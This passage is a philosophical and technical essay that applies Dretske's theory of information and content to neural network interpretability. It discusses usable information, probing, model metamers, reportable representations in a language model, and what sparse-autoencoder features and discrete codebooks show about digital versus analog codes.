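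I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

Let Y be whether the vehicle should be in third gear, which is true for 25 of the 100 speeds. The best prediction rule that doesn't use the speed gives third gear a probability of 0.25 and has an average log loss of 0.81 bits. The speed determines Y, so it carries 0.81 bits about Y in total.

Now suppose the reader can only compare one number with one threshold and give one probability for each side. The best threshold lies between 49 and 50 mph. Above it, no speed calls for third gear. Below it, half the speeds do, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The speed is below the threshold half the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, and this reader can use only 0.31 of the 0.81 bits.

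Next, suppose a layer passes on the speed and adds a second number, the distance between the speed and 37. The speeds for third gear are exactly those within 12 of 37. A single threshold on the second number is now enough to tell every time whether the car is in third gear, and the usable information rises from 0.31 to 0.81 bits. The total information stays at 0.81 bits, and the layer has discarded nothing.

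The example also counts against Chater's first principle. At 43 mph the second number is 6, which carries the information that the speed is either 31 or 43 mph. This is more specific than "25 to 49 mph", so the number carries the range in analog form, yet the reader can use the range perfectly. The range is in digital form only if we describe the number by which side of the threshold it falls on, and that description comes from the reader.

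Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. A spy who knew the encryption scheme and had unlimited computing power could work out the plain text, so the encrypted message and the plain text carry the same total information about the sender's plans. A reader with ordinary computing power can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the message. Similarly, no function of an image's pixels can carry more total information about the image's label than the pixels do, but a network's layers can make that information available to a very simple classifier. The data processing inequality therefore does not hold for usable information.

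When V contains every possible rule, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information, so *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information an "observer-relative generalization" of Shannon's measure. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that the two can differ when V is small. For example, an activation that encodes a property very nonlinearly may carry a lot of information about it but almost none that a linear classifier can use.

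Usable information differs from Dretske's notion in two relevant ways. It is an average that allows for error, so a reader can use information about Y without ever making Y certain. It also measures how much a reader can learn about a property already chosen, so it does not determine which property is the signal's content. For example, a reader who may set the threshold anywhere could tell whether the speed is below 50 mph, below 44, or at least 43. Together, the permitted thresholds distinguish all 100 speeds, so the most specific content relative to the whole set of rules is again the exact speed. Only a particular rule with a particular threshold gives a broader content.

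### What a probe shows

To find out what information a network's activations hold, researchers often train a probe, a separate classifier that predicts some property from the activations. For a language model, the property might be a word's part of speech. Given the model's activation for "love" in "love is blind", the probe should output "noun". Many researchers prefer simple probes, because a powerful one might learn the task itself and so reveal little about the activations.

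Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that this preference makes no sense if the aim is to measure information. They studied BERT, an early language model that computes an activation for each word from the whole sentence. Let S be the sentence, R the activations and T the property. The activations depend only on the sentence, so I(T; R) cannot exceed I(T; S). If no two sentences produce the same activations, one can recover the sentence from them, so I(T; S) cannot exceed I(T; R) either, and the two are equal for every property. On this measure, they write, looking for syntax in the activations is "nonsensical", because we already know that the activations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does.

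The argument assumes that each input produces unique activations, and it ignores rounding. The later injectivity theorem supports a similar assumption for decoder-only models, but BERT is not one. Given the assumption, a better probe always gives a better estimate, because any probe's score is only a lower limit on the information in the activations.

Their experiments show how far such estimates can fall short. They trained probes in eleven languages on BERT's activations and on fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The probe reduced it to 0.23 bits with BERT and to 0.39 with fastText. In Turkish, the probe left 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. But BERT's activations can't contain less information about part of speech than fastText's numbers if the activations are unique,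 because they then determine the word and hence its fastText numbers. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to the difficulty of training a probe on limited data and conclude that research should study how easily information can be extracted.

A simple probe is a reasonable way to test whether information is usable. If a linear classifier can predict a word's part of speech from an activation, any process that can apply a linear rule can use that information. But researchers add the probe themselves, and a probe for temperature would succeed even on the soldered thermostat. A probe's success therefore does not establish that anything inside the network uses the same property, or gets it from the same numbers.

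### Inputs that a network treats alike

Instead of training a new reader, one can look for differences between inputs that do not affect the network's response. Vision scientists have long done this with people. Lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical in colour because human colour vision depends on only three types of receptor. Such stimuli are called metamers.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for artificial networks. They recorded the activations that a natural image produced at one stage of a network. Then they took an image of random noise and, leaving the network fixed, changed the image's pixels step by step until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. They kept the new image only if its activations matched the original's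 much more closely than those of random pairs of natural images matched each other, and if the network gave the new image and the original the same label. They did the same with recorded speech.

People then tried to recognise the metamers. For images, they chose among 16 categories, so chance was about 6%. For speech, they chose which of 793 words came in the middle of a two-second clip. Metamers from early stages closely resembled the originals, but people recognised fewer of those from later stages. In all ten standard image networks, human recognition was close to chance by the last stages, where many metamers looked like noise, although the networks classified them as accurately as the natural images. The two standard speech networks gave similar results, and so did networks trained without labels.

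Adversarial training made metamers from image networks easier for people to recognise, though those from late stages were still harder to recognise than natural images. In this training, researchers repeatedly find small changes to an image that would alter the network's label, and train the network to give the right label anyway. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Feather and colleagues also found that the metamers people failed to recognise were mostly ones that other networks failed to recognise too. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be peculiar to that network, rather than something the task requires it to ignore.

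The activations match only approximately, so the study doesn't establish that any layer has lost the difference between a photograph and its metamer. On the strict definition, the layer may still carry that difference in full. The study does establish that the rest of the network doesn't use the difference when it assigns a label, which is what the looser reading requires.

This result is a problem for the claim that the content is "dog". Suppose a photograph of a dog and a patch of what looks like noise produce nearly the same late activation, and the later stages process them in the same way. For those stages, the activation carries at most the information that the input was a picture of a dog or a pattern like this one. Dretske could reply that people only encounter such patterns by searching for them, so they are not among the relevant possibilities. That is reasonable for a network that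 sorts holiday photographs, but then the content is "dog" only because we have excluded those patterns.

Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) looked for human metamers directly in *MAME*. They altered natural images along directions taken from an image network's features, and used each viewer's answers to find the smallest change that viewer could notice. Viewers were less sensitive to changes based on the network's early features than to those based on its late ones, so Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network matches human vision less well at low levels than at high ones. This need not contradict the seemingly opposite 2023 result, because Feather and colleagues looked for differences that matter to people but that the network does not register, whereas Kamao and colleagues looked for differences that the network registers and people miss.

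### What a language model can report

Metamers test everything after a given stage at once. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) separates one use of an activation from others by looking for the part of a hidden state that a language model can put into words. The study mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was made by the researchers' own company, Anthropic.

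Their method gives each token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. To find it, they calculated how a small change in the hidden state would affect that token's score at the same position and all later ones, then averaged the results over a thousand prompts. The averaging is meant to capture what the model is disposed to output across contexts when a state points in that direction. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at a time. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of states that can be built from a small number of them, typically no more than 25.

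To see whether this part is special, they extracted a direction for each of many concepts by recording the model's state just before it answered "Tell me about" that concept. They split each direction into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. While it did so, they replaced one part of the chosen item's direction with the same part of another item's. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the J-space parts, and in 5% when they swapped the remainders, scaled to the same size. Even the remainder's small effect disappeared when they prevented it from changing the J-space in later layers.

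This is good evidence that naming a concept depends on a small part of the state that represents it. The method defines the J-space by its effect on output tokens, which guarantees some link to report, but that alone would not explain why the much larger remainder has so little effect. The figure of 6 to 7% should be interpreted carefully because it measures variance, not information. A component with little variance can still carry a lot of information, as a faint signal can carry a long message. Apart from some extensions, the method also covers only concepts that a single token can name. In an outside commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) modestly and accurately describe the finding as a "reportable subframe" within a band of intermediate layers.

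A second experiment bears more directly on the looser reading. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the same passage after two different questions. For one, the model had to predict the next word, which required sensitivity to some property of the text, such as its tense. For the other, it had to name the property. In one passage about past events, "past" never appeared among the leading J-space tokens when the model had to predict the next word, but it did when the model had to say when the events took place. The model's predictions matched the tense in either case.

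The model therefore used the information about tense both times, but made it available for report only when the question called for it. In Chater's terms, the information was explicit relative to predicting the next word but, in the first case, not relative to verbal report. It would be a mistake to call the rest of a hidden state "unused", because one process may depend on information that another ignores. When the researchers suppressed the model's J-space, it could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, though it struggled with more complex reasoning.

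The experiment also does not show that the J-space carries tense in digital form. The strength of the direction for "past" varies by degrees and may depend on other features of the passage. The researchers counted the label as present when it ranked among the top ten tokens, a threshold they chose, but later layers may respond to finer differences.

### One content for each reader

For a single reader that responds in a fixed way, and a fixed list of possible inputs, the looser reading gives one most specific content, which is the set of inputs that would have led the reader to respond as it did. At 43 mph, this is "25 to 49 mph" for the gearbox. But suppose the same pair of numbers also drives a warning light that comes on above 40 mph. For the light, the content is "above 40 mph". Neither content is nested in the other, so the same state has a different most specific content for each reader.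 We could combine them into "41 to 49 mph", but neither the gearbox nor the light responds to exactly that range.

The strict definition assigns these contents to the gearbox's response and to the light. In both cases, information is lost one step after the state, not in the state itself. The looser reading attributes to the earlier state what a later state carries in digital form. This is harmless for a chain with one route, but a hidden state in a transformer feeds many later computations.

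The content then depends mostly on what we choose as the reader. If the reader of a middle layer is everything up to the final hidden state, the content is again the exact prompt, because the final state still determines the prompt. If the reader is the step that picks the most probable next token, the content is that the prompt was one of those that make this token the most probable. If the reader is the process that answers a question about tense, the content may be "past".

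This relativity is less arbitrary than relativity to an idealisation. A theorist can choose how to list the states of a retina, but what a gearbox responds to doesn't depend on her choice, and experiments like the swaps can find out what a given part of a network responds to. It is still too much relativity for a theory of belief, because someone's belief that a shop is open has the same content whether it leads her to say so or to walk in. Chater accepts that his distinction between explicit and inexplicit information can't classify mental states absolutely.

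Chater also considers a person who notices a cake shop and walks past. The information that the shop is near does not control what she does, but he counts it as explicit relative to her belief that the shop is there. This description is natural, but it makes the belief itself the reader, so Dretske could not use it to explain how beliefs get their contents.

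## Are the features found inside networks digital codes?

A component that responded to exactly one property, such as "the text is in Arabic script", would be a better candidate for a digital code than a whole hidden state, which determines the entire prompt. Single units rarely respond to just one property. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. When this unit is on, it carries at most the information that the text is one of these.

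Training can favour such mixtures. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a text is equally likely to be of kind A, B, C or D, each followed by a different token, and a single on-off unit helps predict that token. If the unit is on only for A, the average uncertainty about the token is 0.75 × log₂ 3, or about 1.19 bits. If it is on for either A or B, the average is 1 bit, so the prediction is better, although the unit's content is the disjunction "A or B".

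### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers therefore look for features in combinations of units. Their most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few items from a long list. They call the list a dictionary and its items latents. Each latent has a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers as long as the activation, and a strength, which depends on the input. If x is the activation, the autoencoder approximates it as

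x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m,

where b is a constant list, each d is a direction and each f is a strength. To find a strength, the autoencoder takes a weighted sum of the numbers in x, adds a constant and applies ReLU. If the result before ReLU is negative, the strength is exactly 0 and the latent is off.

Training reduces both the squared difference between x and its approximation and a penalty on the strengths. Because of the penalty, only a few latents are on for any one input, even when the dictionary has many more latents than the activation has numbers. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 units. Many of the latents responded to much narrower and more easily described kinds of text than the units did.

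Like a probe, the autoencoder is an external tool that researchers use to read the network's activations. The network itself continues with the original activation, so when the autoencoder assigns a feature a strength of exactly 0, this does not show that the network has discarded anything.

### A latent for dogs

Suppose a text mentions one of 20 equally likely animals, four of which are breeds of dog. A "dog" latent responds to them with these strengths:

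| Strength | Animals that produce it | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Labrador, golden retriever | 3.32 |
| 6 | Poodle | 4.32 |
| 2 | Chihuahua | 4.32 |
| 0 | The 16 animals that are not dogs | 0.32 |

When the latent's strength is 9, it carries in digital form the information that the animal is a labrador or a golden retriever, and it carries "dog" only in analog form. If we record only whether the latent is on or off, all four breeds give the same result, "on". That result carries 2.32 bits, and it carries "dog" in digital form.

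Context can change the most specific information that the strength carries without removing the information "dog". Suppose the strength also depends on how prominent the animal is in the text, so that a labrador mentioned in passing produces a strength of 6. That strength no longer distinguishes a poodle from a labrador. It carries the information that the text either is about a poodle or mentions a labrador in passing, and "dog" is still nested in this.

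Whether a latent's exact strength matters depends partly on how the network uses it. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a latent's effect on the score of each possible next token is approximately proportional to its strength. Suppose the dog latent adds a tenth of its strength to the score for "barked". At a strength of 9, it multiplies the odds of "barked" relative to a token it doesn't affect by about 2.5, and at a strength of 2, by about 1.2. The network therefore responds differently to a labrador and a chihuahua, so the latent is not digital for "dog" relative to this network, even though we can describe it as on or off.

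Real latents are also less reliable than the invented one. Bricken and colleagues examined a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their training data. Of the tokens that turned the latent on, 81% were in Arabic script. The share was 25% when the latent was barely on and 98% when its strength was above 5. So the latent is strong evidence of Arabic script, but even at high strengths it doesn't reach the probability of 1 that Dretske requires.

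The latent also misses some Arabic text. In several examples it stayed off for the prefix that means "the", and another latent came on instead. Even if the first latent responded only to Arabic script, this gap would mean that "on" carried the more specific information "Arabic script other than the prefix", and so carried "Arabic script" only in analog form.

### Splitting and absorption

The properties that latents respond to also depend on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 text, which represents computer data as ordinary characters, in a dictionary of 512 latents. They found three in a dictionary of 4,096 and many more in one of 16,384. Of the three, one responded mainly to letters, one to digits, and one to strings that encode ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. In the smallest dictionary, a latent may carry "base64" in digital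 form, but each of the three narrower latents carries it in analog form.

The narrower latents do not always divide the cases of a broader one neatly. Bricken and colleagues call the pattern "more complex than a tree", because latents can both split and merge as the dictionary grows. Pieces of information, such as "the speed is odd" and "the speed is between 25 and 49 mph", can overlap in the same way.

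Some splits are easy to interpret. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary in which two latents split the words that begin with "L", one for lowercase and one for uppercase. They also found a less obvious kind of failure, which they call absorption. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, one latent seemed to respond to words that begin with "s", but it stayed off for "short", and a latent specific to "short" activated instead.

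The model still had the information about the first letter and could spell the word. The direction of the "short" latent contained a component of the direction for "begins with S", about a fifth as large as the main latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as strong on that word, so it contributed a similar amount. When the researchers set this latent to 0, the model's score for the correct letter fell much more than when they removed any other latent. Once they removed the component for "begins with S", removing the rest of the latent no longer had a significant effect.

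Absorption results from the penalty on active latents. In a small artificial example, Chanin and colleagues gave an autoencoder a general feature that is present 25% of the time and a specific one that is present 5% of the time, only when the general one is. A dictionary with one latent for each feature would have 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 latents active on average. The autoencoder instead learned one latent for "general but not specific" and another for both together, which reduces the average to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 and reconstructs the activation just as well. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered each correctly.

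Absorption therefore occurs because one piece of information is nested in another. Suppose there are 100 equally likely words, of which ten begin with "s", including "short". A latent that is on for all ten carries log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and carries "begins with s" in digital form. A latent that is on for all of them except "short" carries 3.47 bits, because it leaves only nine words open. Its most specific information is that the word begins with "s" and is not "short", so it carries "begins with s" only in analog form. The "short" latent also carries it only in analog form. Only the fact that at least one of these two latents is on carries it in digital form.

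Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. Larger dictionaries and those with fewer active latents had more of it. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the general latents are completely off and one other latent has by far the largest effect.

### Keeping general and specific latents together

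A change in training can reduce absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, arranged the latents in nested groups, like Russian dolls. In their dictionary of 65,536 latents, the first 2,048 had to reconstruct the activation by themselves, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The early latents therefore cannot leave gaps for later ones to fill.

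The table compares this method with a standard one. Both dictionaries had an average of 40 latents on for each token.

| Measure | Standard | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed for each first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in the activations that the dictionary explains | 72% | 70% |

The absorption rate is, roughly, how often a more specific latent activates in place of the general one on words whose first letter a linear probe identifies correctly. The nested method nearly eliminates absorption on this test, but it reconstructs slightly less accurately and takes about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a small model trained on children's stories. In a standard dictionary, the latent for female words did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent. In the nested dictionary, both the general and the specific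 latent activated on "Lily".

This is good evidence that absorption is a fault of the autoencoder and not of the network. But it doesn't identify one level of specificity as the content of the activation. For "Lily", the general latent carries "female word" and the specific latent carries "Lily", each in digital form if the latents are reliable. If we apply Dretske's definition to the two latents together, it selects "Lily", because "female word" is nested in "Lily". If we apply it to each latent separately, there are as many contents as active latents.

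In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any size of dictionary gives a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. They transferred latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones and measured the effect on reconstruction. Some latents, such as one for the phrase "make sure", improved reconstruction because they carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. Others duplicated information that the smaller dictionary already had, but in more specific combinations.

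Leask and colleagues illustrate the second case with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and a blue square turns on two of them. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, and a blue square turns on only one. If all nine figures are equally likely, the "blue" latent carries 1.58 bits and the "blue square" latent carries 3.17, the same as the "blue" and "square" latents together. Both dictionaries therefore describe the figure equally well, but their individual latents carry different information in digital form.

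To see whether real latents have parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents from GPT-2. This autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used an average of four to reconstruct each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that responded to science, famous people, German, space and astronomy, electricity, and words that begin with a capital "E". A language model that read descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

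This does not show that the Einstein latent has the wrong content. Leask and colleagues were looking for the simplest units, whereas Dretske's definition picks out the most specific information, which may be complex. If Einstein is a scientist in every possibility on the list, "scientist" is nested in "Einstein", so one would expect a latent for Einstein to carry both. The breakdown does show that the latent's direction has parts corresponding to some of the nested information. In that respect, the direction is more like a photograph than like Dretske's buzzer.

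Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. That is reasonable for a tool, but it makes the content of a latent depend partly on the researcher's choice. In Chater's terms, each dictionary is a different idealisation of the same activation.

### Circles and hierarchies

Some features do not fit a model in which every latent has one direction and one strength. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature with several dimensions as reducible if it can be divided into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of independent parts. A feature for dog breeds is reducible if each breed has its own direction and only one can be present at a time.

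Engels and colleagues found features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B that seemed irreducible. The activations for the days of the week lay in order around a circle, and so did those for the months. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used these circles in problems about counting forward from a day or month, and experiments that changed the activations supported this.

A single direction would miss some of the information about the day. If the days are placed at equal distances around a circle, with Monday at the far right, the horizontal position is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for both Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for both Thursday and Friday. If the seven days are equally likely, the point on the circle carries 2.81 bits, and its horizontal position carries 1.95 bits on average. A horizontal position of 0.62 carries in digital form the information that the day is Tuesday or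 Sunday.

This odd content results from choosing one direction, since the whole circle distinguishes every day. It also disappears if we turn the line of measurement by five degrees, because all seven days then have different positions on the line and a reader with exact arithmetic can recover the day. A sparse autoencoder tends to divide such a circle among many latents with similar directions, because the sparsity penalty is lower when one latent is active for a region of the circle than when two are active for every point. Some of the splitting in dictionaries may therefore come from representing a continuous circle with a set of discrete latents.

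A circle could also be analog in the ordinary sense, if points between two days stood for times between them. Engels and colleagues report that the circles respect a continuous notion of time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines this using 49,678 passages that end in a weekday. The researchers made seven versions of each passage, differing only in the final day, to test whether activations that seem to lie between two days have moved around the ring or the context has just shifted them. If the context is responsible, a point between Monday and Tuesday need not stand for any time between them.

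The study also compares how sensitive the model's readout is at the days and between them, which matters for Dretske's distinction. If the readout hardly changes near each day and changes sharply in between, the later stages treat points near the same day alike, and the day is in digital form for them. If the readout changes at the same rate everywhere, the later stages respond to the exact position.

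Other work has looked for nesting in the arrangement of directions. According to *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), Kiho Park and colleagues showed that the unembedding layer, which turns the final hidden state into scores for tokens, encodes hierarchies of concepts geometrically. Their method could handle only concepts that a single token can name. The 2026 paper extends the search to earlier layers and to longer names, such as "Babe Ruth", which falls under the category of baseball players.

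If general and specific concepts have related directions, a reader can extract the general information from an activation for the specific concept. This nested information still isn't digital, because the activation also carries the specific information. The related directions may have a simpler cause than a grasp of categories. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes them to which words occur together. Words for dogs and words for animals in general appear near similar words, and a model could learn this pattern without treating "animal" as following from "dog".

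### Making a network use discrete codes

Researchers can also require a network to use digital codes, instead of searching for them in a finished network. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, observed that no feature is ever truly off in the continuous activations of ordinary networks. They gave each chosen part of a transformer a list of codes, each a fixed list of numbers. When that part produces an activation, the network finds the few codes most similar to it and passes on their sum instead. They then continued training the network so that it could work with this restriction.

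If part of a network can use only one of 10,000 codes, its output can carry at most log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. All activations that select the same code produce the same output, so information is actually lost, unlike in the clustering that researchers had measured with bins. The code carries in digital form the information that the input was one of those that select it.

Tamkin and colleagues first tested the method on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states. Each state has a two-digit number and can be followed by ten others. The layers they examined had only 128 units, but the network learned separate codes for the states. When a code for a state was on, the machine was in that state 97.1% of the time on average. The best single units, set to detect the same share of cases, were right 70.5% of the time.

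The codes also affected what the network did, which a probe alone cannot show. When the researchers replaced the codes for one state with those for another, the network's predictions shifted almost entirely to those appropriate for the new state.

Coarse codes made the networks less accurate. The original network scored 96.8% on a test of whether it moved correctly from state to state. The version the researchers analysed in detail, which used one code at a time in both kinds of component, scored 63.7%. A version that could combine 128 codes at a time scored 95.8%, but it could also preserve much finer differences between inputs. In a larger network trained on Wikipedia, using eight codes at a time in the attention components reduced the accuracy of next-token predictions from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the same as an ordinary network less than half its size.

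The restriction also covers only part of what passes through the network. A transformer has a residual stream, a running total to which each component adds its output. Tamkin and colleagues restricted the outputs before they were added, but did not restrict the stream itself. Information that each component drops can therefore still reach later layers through the stream, so the hidden state as a whole need not lose it.

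Even a perfectly discrete code may not correspond to a property that people would recognise. A definite set of inputs selects the code, but that set may include a few odd cases, as the figure of 97.1% suggests. If we count those cases as possible, the code's most specific content includes them.

### Doubts about dictionaries in 2026

Researchers still question how far the latents in a dictionary describe the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares them with random baselines. The comparison is useful because a latent's description usually comes from the texts that activate it. If random directions did as well on the usual tests, passing them would be weak evidence that training had given the network a code for the property described.

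*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that some latents respond to unrelated things (hidden polysemanticity) and some duplicate one another (redundancy). On Dretske's account, these are separate problems. A latent that responds to unrelated things has a disjunctive content, like the unit that responds to both citations and Korean text. Duplicate latents have the same content if they activate on exactly the same inputs. This duplication does not make the content ambiguous, but it makes the number of latents a poor guide to the number of contents.

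There is still fairly good reason to think latents are useful descriptions, since changing them often affects the output as their labels predict. The evidence that they form a definite set of digital codes is much weaker, because their number and boundaries vary with the dictionary and few activate exactly when a simple property is present.

### What would make a code a concept?

Even if we found a component that was on exactly when a text mentioned a dog, that would not be enough to make it a concept. The same is true of the speedometer's third tone. On Dretske's 1988 account, what the component indicates would also have to explain its effect on what the system does.

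Experiments can test part of this. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent's contribution, the model predicted Arabic characters less well. When they fixed the latent at its highest observed strength, the model generated text that fitted the latent's description. The latent's direction therefore affects the output as expected. These experiments don't show why it has this effect, which depends on the network's training. Training plausibly strengthened the connection between this direction and Arabic characters because Arabic text usually continues in Arabic.

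The autoencoder is trained separately from the network, to reconstruct activations with few latents. This is why the latent for words that begin with "s" stays off for "short". The network's training did not produce that gap, since the model can spell the word. To find the content of a structure in the network, we have to look at the direction and its effects, as well as when the autoencoder turns a latent on.

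The gap also raises the question of when the latent is in error. If it means "begins with S", it is wrong not to activate on "short". If it means "begins with S but is not 'short'", it is right not to. This is the disjunction problem in reverse, with a missing case instead of an extra one. A wolf that activates a "dog" latent raises the original problem. In both cases, we can't determine what the latent means from the list of inputs or from the label a researcher gives it.

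Activation strength complicates this further, because when the Arabic latent is barely active, the text is in Arabic script only a quarter of the time. We could call the other cases errors, or we could treat weak activation as a low degree of confidence, which would be roughly accurate here. Dretske's requirement of probability 1 rules out the second interpretation.

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed criteria for saying that activations in a language model represent a property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) explains that, under these criteria, the activations must have a suitable informational and causal role in a particular task and must be able to misrepresent the property. The codes for machine states come close to meeting these criteria. They carry information about the state, the network uses them to predict the next one, and when researchers insert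 the wrong code, the network predicts as if it were in the wrong state. But the researchers caused that error, so the case would be stronger if the network sometimes selected the wrong code by itself and this explained its wrong predictions.

*Representation in large language models* raises two objections to Harding's proposal. The first is that if representation is relative to a task, explaining one task tells us less about what the model does in others. The second is to the requirement of misrepresentation, which the paper rejects partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still lead to success. For example, an animal that treats every mushroom as poisonous may be wrong about most of them and still avoid being poisoned. This shows that error need not cause failure, but not that a state could have a content without any possibility of error. The objection about tasks seems harder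 to answer, because if the same activation represents "dog" in one task and nothing in another, the criteria give a content for each task rather than one content for the activation.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers sets the more demanding goal of interpreting AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. One of his challenges, thought logging, is to build a system that records all of an AI system's relevant attitudes over time. He considers both sparse autoencoders and philosophical theories of content as possible methods.

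We often cannot tell what a text says from a list of the latents it activates. The "dog" latent may be active whether the text asserts that there is a dog outside, denies it, or expresses a wish for one. If the latents for "dog", "cat" and "chase" are all active, we cannot tell from their labels which animal is chasing the other. A larger dictionary might have a latent for "dog chasing a cat", as it might for "blue square", but there are far too many possible propositions for each to have its own latent.

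Dretske's "*s* is *F*" at least has the form of a proposition. A latent that activates at some position in a text could carry the information that the text mentions a dog there. To count as the belief that there is a dog outside, this activation would also need to be about the world beyond the text and affect what the system says and does as that belief would.
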